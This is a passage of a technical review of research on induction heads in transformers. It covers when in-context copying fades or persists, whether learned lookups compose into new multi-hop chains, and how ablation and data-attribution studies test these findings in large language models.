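$$\Delta\tau\propto(K_2-K)^{-2},\qquad K_2\approx 7{,}000 .$$

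By this formula, the circuit lasts about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and about 100 times as long with 6,400 as with 1,000. At 7,000 chains that time becomes infinite, and with more chains the circuit should stay permanently.

This threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a circuit lasts forever. A second estimate used the share of chains on which the model did better than pair counting. That share began to fall at around 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000 if the decline continued in a straight line. Between the two thresholds, a model may memorize only some of the chains.

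To find out what limits memorizing, the researchers built a small network with only the chain-recognizing circuit. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the part that predicts lowered the threshold about tenfold. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs hardly changed it. So recognizing a chain seems relatively easy, and the limit comes from storing the chains' probabilities and retrieving the right ones.

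The speed and capacity explanations can both be right if there are two thresholds, one for whether the circuit forms, which depends on speed, and one for whether it can be permanent, which depends on capacity. A capacity limit could also explain why the regression models of Raventós and colleagues kept moving towards the general solution when trained on many tasks, although widening the larger of those models did not raise its threshold.

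### What makes the circuit last longer

**Regularization** can preserve in-context learning, depending on its strength and which parts of the model it penalizes. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, and in-context learning no longer declined during the run. They infer that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again, and the model did not memorize the labels either. Penalizing only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder also helped, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. This agrees with the one-layer theory of the race, in which weight decay on the attention part makes the in-context solution fade.

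Gibson, Cui and Reddy still saw transience with a weight decay of 0.001. At their step size of 0.001, AdamW in its usual form removes only a millionth of each weight per step, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

More varied data mostly delay the loss of in-context learning. In the character task, more classes led to a higher peak and a slower decline. More drawings per class also raised the peak, at least up to 20, but made the decline steeper. With 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 drawings worked better than 1,600 classes of 160. A moderate skew in class frequencies delayed both the peak and the decline, but with a strong skew the model never learned to use the context. In-context learning was also transient when the items were token embeddings from a language model instead of images. Anand and colleagues reset the embeddings during training, which is another way to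 keep a model from relying on memorized tokens.

The studies disagree about width. Singh and colleagues found that wider models had higher peaks and slower declines. When they trained models on copying alone or memorizing alone, width consistently helped only memorizing, so they suggest that a wider residual stream reduces competition for space. Park and colleagues found that a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair counting appeared. They think the wider model memorized faster. Both explanations could be true, since extra width might help memorization develop first and also give the circuit more room once it exists. The studies also used different tasks and depths, and neither separates these effects. Depth by itself had no consistent effect in the character task.

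In-context learning may return even after it declines completely. Singh and colleagues saw it fade and later return in one setting with feed-forward layers and only five drawings per class, so they avoided claims about the long-run behavior of those models.

Stopping early preserves a circuit that has already formed, but it doesn't help if the model memorized the data before the circuit could form. With moderately skewed data, it can also preserve the combination of memorizing and in-context learning that Chan and colleagues found. The training loss doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps falling as the circuit disappears. Finding the right time requires testing the model repeatedly during training with sequences it can't solve from memorized knowledge, such as new chains or reassigned labels.

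## Can learned in-context steps be combined in ways never trained?

An induction circuit performs a single lookup. Many tasks need several steps in a row, such as a lookup followed by another lookup or by a change to upper case. To find out whether a model can combine learned steps in new ways, researchers train it on some combinations and test it on the rest.

### A test with four steps

Suppose a model reads some letter pairs, a short string and the names of two steps, and must apply the steps to the string in order. The letter pairs in this context are "a c", "c d", "d b" and "b a". The possible steps are copy, lookup (replace each letter with the one that follows it in the letter pairs, keeping its case), upper case and reverse. The table gives the correct output for the string "ab" under each of the sixteen ordered pairs of steps. Training covers twelve of these step pairs and leaves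 out the four in bold.

| First step | then copy | then lookup | then upper case | then reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | ab | ca | AB | ba |
| Lookup | ca | **dc** | **CA** | ac |
| Upper case | AB | **CA** | AB | BA |
| Reverse | ba | ac | **BA** | ab |

A composing model applies the second step to the output of the first, so it gets all four held-out pairs right. A memorizing model has learned a separate procedure for each of the twelve trained pairs. It may use the context correctly on all of them, but it has no procedure for two lookups in a row, so it might stop after the first and answer "ca".

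One of the four held-out pairs, "reverse, upper case", is a weak test because it does the same thing as "upper case, reverse", which the model was trained on. A model that ignores the order of the two names would pass it. The other three held-out pairs each require a function that no trained pair computes. The sixteen pairs compute only eight different functions.

### New combinations that compute an old function

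This overlap can account for most of a model's apparent success. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained three-layer transformers to apply sequences of steps to six-letter strings. In one data set, the steps were six random one-to-one letter substitutions, and no two sequences computed the same function. Models trained only on the final outputs of 80% of the sequences scored 0% on the rest, whether the sequences had two steps or six. When the researchers padded the sequences with a step that does nothing, many sequences computed the same function, and accuracy on held-out sequences was nearly perfect.

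A second data set used operations such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, which often give the same result in different orders. The researchers controlled how many held-out sequences of operations had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did. For these figures, two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs agreed on at least 1% of inputs. When the researchers required 95% agreement instead, accuracy on sequences with no equivalent was 84%, because many partial equivalents remained in the training data.

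*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* reported in 2023 that a transformer trained on very few compositions can generalize to exponentially many. It also reported limited success for models trained only on final outputs. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that this limited success came from padding steps and from averaging over trained and held-out compositions.

The score of 0% doesn't show that models can't combine steps they have mastered, because these models never practiced a single step on its own. The training data do determine the missing answers, but only indirectly. Let $g_{ij}$ be the function that applies step $i$ and then step $j$. If training covers the three pairs on the right-hand side, the held-out pair $a, b$ follows from

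$$g_{ab} = g_{ib}\circ g_{ij}^{-1}\circ g_{aj},$$

where the rightmost function comes first. The model would have to work out how to undo one trained pair, which is harder than putting two known steps together.

Training models to write out every intermediate result trained them on the single steps, and these models were nearly perfect on held-out sequences of the trained length. Writing out a result also makes it an ordinary input token, so the next step receives it in a familiar form. The models were still less accurate when steps appeared in different positions in the test than in training. In the four-step example, leaving out the whole "lookup" row would also hold out four pairs, but training would then never include a lookup as the first step.

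### Two lookups in a row

The simplest chain for an induction circuit is the two-hop lookup, which leads from a to c if the context contains "a b" and "b c". The shared token b is called the bridge. A $k$-hop lookup follows $k$ such pairs.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a transformer with $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers and one head per layer can perform $k$ hops. In its version of the task, every hop leads to an earlier position in the sequence, and the model computes the hops from all positions in parallel. After two layers, each position holds the location where its first hop ends. In the third layer, each position attends to that location and copies where the next hop leads, which makes two hops. A fourth layer makes four hops, and each further layer doubles the number again. Following one hop per layer would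 instead take $k+1$ layers.

| Hops | Layers with doubling | Layers with one hop each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 | 6 | 17 |

Doubling uses close to the fewest layers possible if a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing is true. The conjecture is that computers with limited memory need many rounds of communication to tell one large ring from two rings of half the size. If so, the depth of a transformer of limited width must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. Transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on the task needed about the predicted depth and learned a mechanism similar to doubling.

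### How a small transformer learns the chain

Both methods need three layers for two hops, so depth doesn't favor either. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that a three-layer transformer with one head per layer learned to follow one link at a time. Each training sequence contained five separate chains of the form "a b", "b c", with tokens newly drawn from a set of 30, and the model had to predict the end of one chain.

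For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned to guess among the five end tokens. It raised the logits of tokens that came second in a pair and lowered the logits of tokens that came first. Each bridge appeared once in each position, so the two effects canceled out for bridges, leaving the end tokens with higher logits.

After about 800 training steps, the model abruptly began to give the right answer. The first two layers now worked as an induction circuit that retrieved the bridge b. The third layer then used b to find the position tagged with b, which held c.

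To explain the delay, Guo and colleagues reduced this mechanism to three numbers, one for each layer. Let $w_1$ be the strength of the tags, $w_2$ the strength with which the second layer retrieves the bridge, and $\gamma$ the strength of matching in the third layer. The score of the right position in the third layer is then

$$\gamma\, w_1 w_2 .$$

Before training, attention is spread over the whole context. For a context of 23 tokens, the simplified model starts with $w_1=1/24$ and $w_2=1/47$, so the third layer receives less than a thousandth of the full signal. In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then all three strengths rose together. A single induction circuit has a similar delay, but a chain adds another factor to the product.

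This experiment shows that gradient descent can teach a model to chain two lookups, but every training sequence required two hops, so it doesn't show that a model trained only on single lookups could chain them. The training did generalize to contexts with more chains. Before fine-tuning, when the context included one distracting chain, the language model Llama-2-7B chose almost at random between the ends of the two chains. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain, it usually gave the right answer even with five chains in the context.

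### What the second lookup has to read

The chain works only if the second layer writes the bridge in a form that the third layer can compare with the tags. With $e_a$ for the embedding of token $a$, and without normalization, the scores in the two lookups are

$$e_a^\top \underbrace{W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}}_{M_1}\, e_{a'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_b^\top \underbrace{W_{OV}^{(2)\top}W_{QK}^{(3)}W_{OV}^{(1)}}_{M_2}\, e_{b'} ,$$

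where $a'$ and $b'$ are the tokens in the tags. Both matrices must give equal tokens the highest score. Training on single lookups in the first two layers shapes $M_1$, but the loss doesn't depend on $M_2$, so success on single lookups doesn't guarantee a working chain. Training on some chains may not be enough either. If $M_2$ is a table with one entry per trained bridge, the chain fails at any other bridge, however well the first lookup works.

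The theory of Musat and colleagues, which also covers $k$-hop lookup, shows how specific this link is. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the third layer can receive a token in four forms: unchanged, as written by the first head, as written by the second, or as passed on by both. The second lookup depends on one of the 64 weights that the theory gives the third QK matrix. There is one weight for each combination of query-side form, key-side form and basic relation (same token, usual partner, same position or previous position).

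### A shared format in language models

A model with many heads could avoid learning each link separately if all the relevant heads used the same format. Song and colleagues propose that language models do this, an idea they call the common bridge representation hypothesis. It extends the alignment they had seen between the two layers of their small copying model. In the ideal case, there is one low-dimensional subspace $\mathcal V$ such that

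$$\mathcal V=\operatorname{span}\big(W_{OV,j}\big)=\operatorname{span}\big(W_{QK,k}^\top\big)$$

for every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$. The earlier heads write only into $\mathcal V$, and the later heads read only from it.

They tested this on GPT-2 and several larger models, using sequences in which a random segment occurs three times, and measured how well each model predicted the third copy. After screening, they had an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model. If every pair of heads needed its own format, a model with those counts would need 63 separate matches.

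In one test, exchanging the QK matrices among the induction heads changed the probability of the correct tokens only a little, but replacing these matrices with ones from heads outside the group lowered it sharply. Exchanging the OV matrices among the previous-token heads gave the same pattern. The heads in each group are therefore close to interchangeable, as expected if they share a format.

For a more direct test, Song and colleagues estimated the subspace from the strongest reading directions of all the induction heads' QK matrices. It had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the embedding dimension in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all attention heads. With $V$ for the matrix whose columns span the subspace, the two edits were

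$$W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}\,(I-VV^\top)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}\,VV^\top .$$

Accuracy fell heavily when the first edit removed the subspace from what the heads can read, but only mildly when the second edit removed everything else. The second result is more informative because removing the strongest directions from many heads might lower accuracy for other reasons, but it would be surprising if so few dimensions were nearly sufficient by accident. The results were similar for copying with a change to upper case and for two other tasks.

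These experiments test the link between a previous-token head and an induction head within an induction circuit. They don't test a chain of steps that was absent from training. A shared format would make such chains easier, because a head that already reads from the subspace could use the output of any head that writes to it. But it would not by itself connect one lookup to the next, because the induction heads would also have to write their results in a form that the next lookup can read.

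### Why stored facts are harder to chain

Transformers face another obstacle when chaining facts memorized in their weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, each linking one entity to another through a relation. They also trained it on many two-hop facts, such as "the birth year of Barack's wife is 1964", but 5% of the single facts were used in none of these two-hop facts.

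The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy was at most 9.2% on new chains of facts it had been trained on in other chains. This accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as much training, a delayed generalization known as grokking. The other 5% of facts never appeared in training chains. Although the model had learned each of them individually, its accuracy on chains made from them was still zero after 2 million steps.

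The delayed success is consistent with training favoring solutions that store less. A model that memorizes all 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts in the training data must store about 314,000 items. A model that composes facts needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items, with one copy in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. The need for two copies also explains the failure, because nothing in training requires the upper layers to store a fact that never serves as a second hop.

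On a comparison task, the same kind of model succeeded with facts it had never used in comparisons. To decide which of two people is younger, it retrieved both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the composition experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and tested the two hops separately. In the table, a "new" fact is one the model learned on its own but never practiced in a chain. The looped model uses the same weights for its lower four and upper four layers.

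| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| New | Practiced | Partial success, even later | 97% |
| Practiced | New | Near chance | 97% |
| New | New | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model failed only on chains whose second hop was new. Zhang and colleagues explain that when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. Consistent with this, a linear map could predict the upper layers' result almost perfectly for single facts, but not for two-hop questions. Training the upper layers further on the new facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens, substantially improved accuracy on the failing chains.

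Looping solves the problem because the second pass can use everything the first pass stored. Looping also requires the first pass to output the bridge in a form that the same weights can read. The cosine similarity between the bridge's internal vector and its vector near the input was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. On facts from real data, written in ordinary language, the looped model reached 79% with a new second hop and 66% with two new hops.

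*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, after extended training, transformers with shared weights absorbed new facts faster in some settings but still had only limited success in transferring the reasoning pattern to other domains.

In-context lookup avoids the storage problem. The pair "b c" is in the sequence, where every layer can attend to it, so the model doesn't need a second copy in its upper layers. The lookup still needs a matching format, so looping might help here too.

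### Information that the model doesn't use

A model can extract the right information from its context and still fail on a new combination. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, built regression tasks from six modules, each a full set of weights for a small neural network. A task code $z$ determines how the modules combine:

$$W(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m\theta_m .$$

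The transformer was given input-output examples from the resulting network and had to predict the output for a new input. Training left out some combinations of modules. An ordinary transformer did fairly well on the trained combinations and failed on the others. A linear readout fitted only on trained combinations could still recover $z$ from the transformer's residual stream on the new ones, so the model had identified the task but couldn't carry it out.

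Kobayashi and colleagues give explicit weights with which a simplified transformer combines modules correctly, so lack of capacity was not the obstacle. In a second model, the transformer only produced a code, and a separate learned component used that code to build the network that made the prediction. With this separation, the model succeeded on the held-out combinations but failed completely on tasks that weren't made from the six modules, where the ordinary transformer still had limited success.

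Performance also depended on which modules were combined in training. Suppose there are three modules, and training combines the first two but always shows the third alone. Every module then occurs in training, but nothing forces the model to store the third in a form compatible with the others. When trained on data split this way, the second model did much worse on new combinations.

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of training tasks instead. Each task was to compute $ax+by \bmod p$ with a different pair $(a,b)$. As the number of training tasks increased, transformers began to solve tasks with unseen pairs. This required at least two layers. In deeper models the ability disappeared with further training, so it was transient, like copying.

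### Why easy examples help

Long chains are hard to learn from final answers alone. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove this for chains that alternate between the weights and the context. With $N$ elements and $k$ steps, the model must compute

$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x).$$

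Each $\sigma_i$ is a rearrangement of the $N$ elements given in the context, and each $\pi_i$ is a fixed rearrangement that the model has to learn. If $k$ is a power of two, $\log_2 k+1$ layers can compute the chain by doubling, but the weights can be hard to find. The proof covers methods that learn from approximate averages over the data, which is roughly how gradient descent works. If such a method sees only full-length chains, it needs either $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries for these averages or a precision of $N^{-\Omega(k)}$, where $\Omega(k)$ means at least in proportion to $k$. In practice, the data or computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

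The reason is that a learner can't improve a partly correct guess one step at a time. Suppose it guesses which way one path goes at each of the $k$ hidden steps. If even one of these guesses is wrong, the random rearrangements that follow send the path somewhere unrelated, and the learner can infer almost nothing from the final answer about the other guesses. With 10 elements and 8 steps, there are $10^8$ possible combinations of guesses for one path.

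Short chains remove this difficulty. In an example with one hidden step, the model can undo the visible rearrangement and read off where the hidden one sent the element, so there are only $8\times10=80$ entries to learn. After that, two-step examples only require the model to join two known steps, and four-step examples to join two known pairs. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the full task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with $N$ and $k$ if the chains double in length from one stage of training to the next, or if training mixes all these lengths from the start. In earlier experiments by Sanford and colleagues, $k$-hop lookup was similarly difficult to learn unless the training data included chains with fewer hops.

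The guarantee covers new rearrangements in the context, but the training data include chains of the full length. It therefore explains how a model can learn long chains efficiently, but does not establish whether a model trained on one and two hops will succeed on four.

Easy examples can also help when they appear in the context. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that applies two modular exponentials in a row. Transformers whose contexts began with examples of the separate subtasks could solve unseen combined tasks without any example of the combination.

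## Do the findings from small transformers hold in large language models?

Large language models are trained on too much data for researchers to check easily whether a task is new to them. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote familiar kinds of prompts with arbitrary symbols, so that the prompts were unlikely to have appeared in training. They then tested whether models could still solve these prompts without their induction heads.

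### Prompts rewritten with symbols

For each model, they scored every attention head on blocks of 25 random tokens followed by an exact copy. They removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores by setting their attention weights to zero. For comparison, they also removed 50 randomly chosen heads, repeating the draw five times. Llama2-7B has 1,024 heads, so 50 is about 5%.

One task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For example, "Matthew" completes "Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to". The rewritten version replaced the names with strings such as "&^" and "#$". The other task was to classify an object as a sport, a plant or an animal after 20 examples. Symbols replaced the three categories, so the model had to infer each symbol's meaning from the examples.

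Removing the induction heads made little difference on the ordinary prompts, but on the rewritten prompts it lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads did. Song and colleagues suggest that models can answer the ordinary prompts from memorized knowledge but need the induction heads when symbols make that knowledge useless. The symbols are tokens that appeared in training but are used here in an unfamiliar role, so the test doesn't involve the untrained embeddings that make unused tokens hard to tell apart.

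They also tested arithmetic, using the GSM8K school problems and a symbolized version of 12 of them, which had random numbers and used symbols for the names and objects. Each prompt began with ten worked examples. The table shows the share of correct answers for two models, each with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads.

| Model and problems | All heads | Without 100 induction heads | Without 150 | Without 250 | Without 250 random heads |
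|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama2-70B, symbolized | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama3-70B, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama3-70B, symbolized | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

In arithmetic, scores on the ordinary problems fell as well, probably because a written solution has to copy its own intermediate results whether or not the names are familiar. The symbolized problems started with higher scores because Song and colleagues chose ones that Llama2-7B could already solve. This difference in difficulty makes it hard to isolate the effect of the symbols.

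### What removing a head can show

A head's output on a given input, $o(x)$, consists of an average and a deviation from it:

$$o(x)=\bar o+\big(o(x)-\bar o\big).$$

Setting the head's output to zero removes both the constant part $\bar o$ and the part that varies with the input. Later layers may depend on $\bar o$ even though it carries no information about the input, so accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to induction. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\bar o$, which removes only the part that varies. Comparing with random heads also partly controls for this problem, but random heads may differ from induction heads in layer and output size.

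Removing a head can also understate its role if other heads can take over. Llama3-70B's scores on symbolized problems hardly changed until 150 induction heads were removed. The model may have many spare induction heads, or the random-token test may have ranked the important ones too low.

A head that copies on random tokens may do something else on ordinary prompts. If removing the head lowers accuracy, the model needs the head, but not necessarily its copying. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) used the opposite intervention, adding vectors from the outputs of induction heads to Llama2-70B's internal state. This improved the model's classifications when the prompt contained no examples, so the outputs carry useful information about the labels.

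Removing induction heads has the clearest effect when the task is to continue a pattern. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed somewhat above chance, and removing random heads had little effect on any of the three models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B recognized fewer examples of a pattern without its top induction heads. The effect on examples without a pattern was mixed across models.

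### Do other heads matter more for few-shot learning?

Few-shot learning means performing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "name the capital of this country". To find these heads, they average each head's output over prompts for a task with correct example answers, insert that average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measure how much it raises the probability of the right answer.

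In seven of the 12 models compared, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so removing induction heads can disable some function-vector heads too.

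Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing each kind while keeping the top heads of the other kind. They used mean ablation on 19 few-shot tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way affected accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it sharply. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

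The result was different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between an early and a late token of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think the use of different measures explains much of the disagreement with earlier work.

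Song and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of head, so their 50 induction heads may have included some function-vector heads. The tasks also differed. The answers to the rewritten prompts were symbols already in the prompt, so an induction circuit could copy them, but it can't produce a capital city that isn't in the prompt. Induction heads could be essential for tasks whose answers can be copied and nearly irrelevant to tasks like naming capitals.

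Removal studies disagree on how much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, cite work by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a few induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract patterns. Yin and Steinhardt object that this work did not control for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's test without the overlapping heads, and removing function-vector heads again harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. But models that gained layers during training or reused the same layers depended more on induction heads than a standard model did.

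### Are induction heads needed during training?

Induction heads might be necessary for a model to develop few-shot learning during training, even if they contribute little to it afterwards. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction head had earlier been a function-vector head. They conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

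*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this idea in a model with a billion parameters. During training, the researchers left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the context, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The number of excluded tokens did not cause this drop, because accuracy after 5,000 steps was 93.5% when the researchers excluded equally many random tokens, compared with 13.3% when they excluded the tokens that completed repeated pairs.

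The altered model could still learn tasks whose answers it had to generate rather than copy. On 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the prompt by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that excluded the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, perhaps because the ordinary model copied wrong answers from the examples.

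Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model, so they probably don't need a strong induction circuit to form first. A weak one might help, since one head still had a high prefix-matching score.

### Tracing induction heads to training examples

Şahin and colleagues removed a whole category of training signal. In January 2026, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead looked for the individual training examples that most help a head form. They estimate the influence of an example $z$ as

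$$-\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f ,$$

where $\theta_h$ are the head's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, $f$ measures how well the head does its job, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Roughly, an example is influential if learning from it also improves the head.

They checked these estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. During the period when the heads form, they either ignored the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total) or duplicated them. They kept the data order and random seeds the same. Ignoring these examples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random examples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way.

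The most influential examples were highly repetitive. Many came from LaTeX documents, XML files and program code, and some were meaningless strings such as "Aczg" written over and over. This agrees with the studies of small transformers, where repetition within a sequence strengthens the circuit's training signal. Examples identified for one induction head also affected the others.

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had ignored or duplicated the examples. The influential examples were spread evenly through training, and the induction score still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in one period. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the circuit forms as many examples steadily accumulate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes sudden changes in the influence of repeated patterns as a language model develops. The two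 findings are compatible if useful examples are always available but the model's response to them changes.

A stronger intervention can almost entirely prevent the circuit from forming. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a two-layer attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. They identified the tokens most closely connected with the induction circuit, mainly later occurrences of repeated phrases, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed in any of the four runs. Higher weights made them form earlier and more strongly. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while those with the normal weight of 1 had one or two.

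Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model turn the patterns in influential examples into programs that generate artificial text. In a 14-million-parameter model, 25,000 artificial examples worked better than the same number of influential natural ones, but at 100,000 the natural examples worked better. They attribute this to the limited variety of the generated text. That is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that varied patterns matter in their copying task, but it doesn't show a threshold of variety below which the circuit fails to form.

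Their interventions also changed the difference in loss between early and late tokens along with the induction heads. They treat this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning in general. That conclusion is too strong because this measure mainly reflects copying and provides little evidence about few-shot tasks. Repetitive training data could also have improved the measure independently of the heads they measured.

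### Which statistics of a text predict the circuit?

Aoyama and colleagues asked when repetition in a corpus is enough to produce induction heads. They describe repetition by its frequency, $P_A$, which is the share of positions whose token has occurred before in the context, and its reliability, $P_B$, which is the probability that the same successor follows that token again. Both exclude a token that directly follows itself. They generated data from how often one token follows another in ordinary web text, varied $P_A$ and $P_B$, and trained 60 two-layer models.

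Induction heads formed when both numbers were high enough. The fitted boundary is

$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}.$$

The successor must repeat about 37% of the time if 10% of positions have a repeated token, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. Reliability matters more than frequency, so the total number of repeated pairs, proportional to $P_A P_B$, isn't enough to predict the outcome. This makes sense because a head that copies successors is usually wrong when they rarely repeat.

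Induction heads did not form when each token was independent of the one before it, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. This result is harder to reconcile with the small studies. Competition from a bigram table can't explain the heads' absence, because there were no global bigrams to learn. Other measures showed some signs of copying in these models, so the absence may partly depend on how one defines an induction head.

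Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for when the heads start to form. With $B$ sequences per update and $C$ tokens per sequence, the number of updates is

$$U\approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}} .$$

For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the sequence length reduces the updates to about 1,800 but increases the tokens to 60 million. The formula closely matched models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size did not improve the prediction.

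In several theories of small transformers, the induction circuit forms later when contexts are longer because the right token is harder to find. In ordinary text, a longer context also contains more repeated token pairs, and each update includes more tokens. These two advantages seem to outweigh the harder search, at least when training time is measured in updates. The theories may still be right about the search, since they assume a fixed number of useful repetitions.

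### A stronger circuit that the model uses less

If repetition builds induction heads, adding more of it to the training text might improve a model. Sabry and Belz tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed passages of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy, into the training text. They reduced the share of these passages to zero by the end of training, and used the same amount of computation for all models of the same size.

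Adding copying practice to training made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot results. Among the billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list. Its performance also fell the most when Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. They infer that copying practice spreads the computation over more heads, none of which is essential. We therefore can't judge from a high induction score how much a model relies on the circuit for anything besides copying.

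### Which predictions have been tested?

| Prediction from small transformers | Test in language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit works for known tokens in new roles | Head removal, up to 70 billion parameters | Supported, though other heads may contribute |
| Repetition strengthens the circuit | Changed training data, up to 1 billion parameters | Supported |
| Longer contexts delay the circuit | Measured in models up to 7 billion parameters | More tokens, but fewer updates |
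| The circuit can fade after forming | Observed in models up to 6.9 billion parameters | Some heads weaken or change roles |
| Too few repeated patterns prevent the circuit | Artificial data, 14 million parameters | Variety helps, but no threshold found |
| Slowing memorization favours the circuit | Apparently none | Unknown |
| Varied distances prevent a positional shortcut | Apparently none | Unknown |

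There is only partial evidence that induction fades in large language models. In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, and many heads peaked early and then declined. Some small transformers lost the ability to copy, but a decline in individual heads doesn't show that a large model has lost it too. Training on natural text continues to reward some form of copying, because the text keeps introducing new repeated phrases that the model can't have memorized.

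It is hard to test large models on new combinations of steps because nobody can be sure which combinations their training data contained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems whose answers are all one too high. In several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it found heads that carry the "add one" step from the examples to the next problem. The mechanism resembles an induction circuit that copies a function instead of a token. This suggests that the circuit's basic design extends beyond copying tokens, but the models may have seen the same combination of steps in training.

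Tests of how the circuit forms have also used much smaller models than tests of what it does. Researchers have removed heads from models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the largest model trained on altered data, in a follow-up study by Şahin and colleagues, had 2.8 billion.
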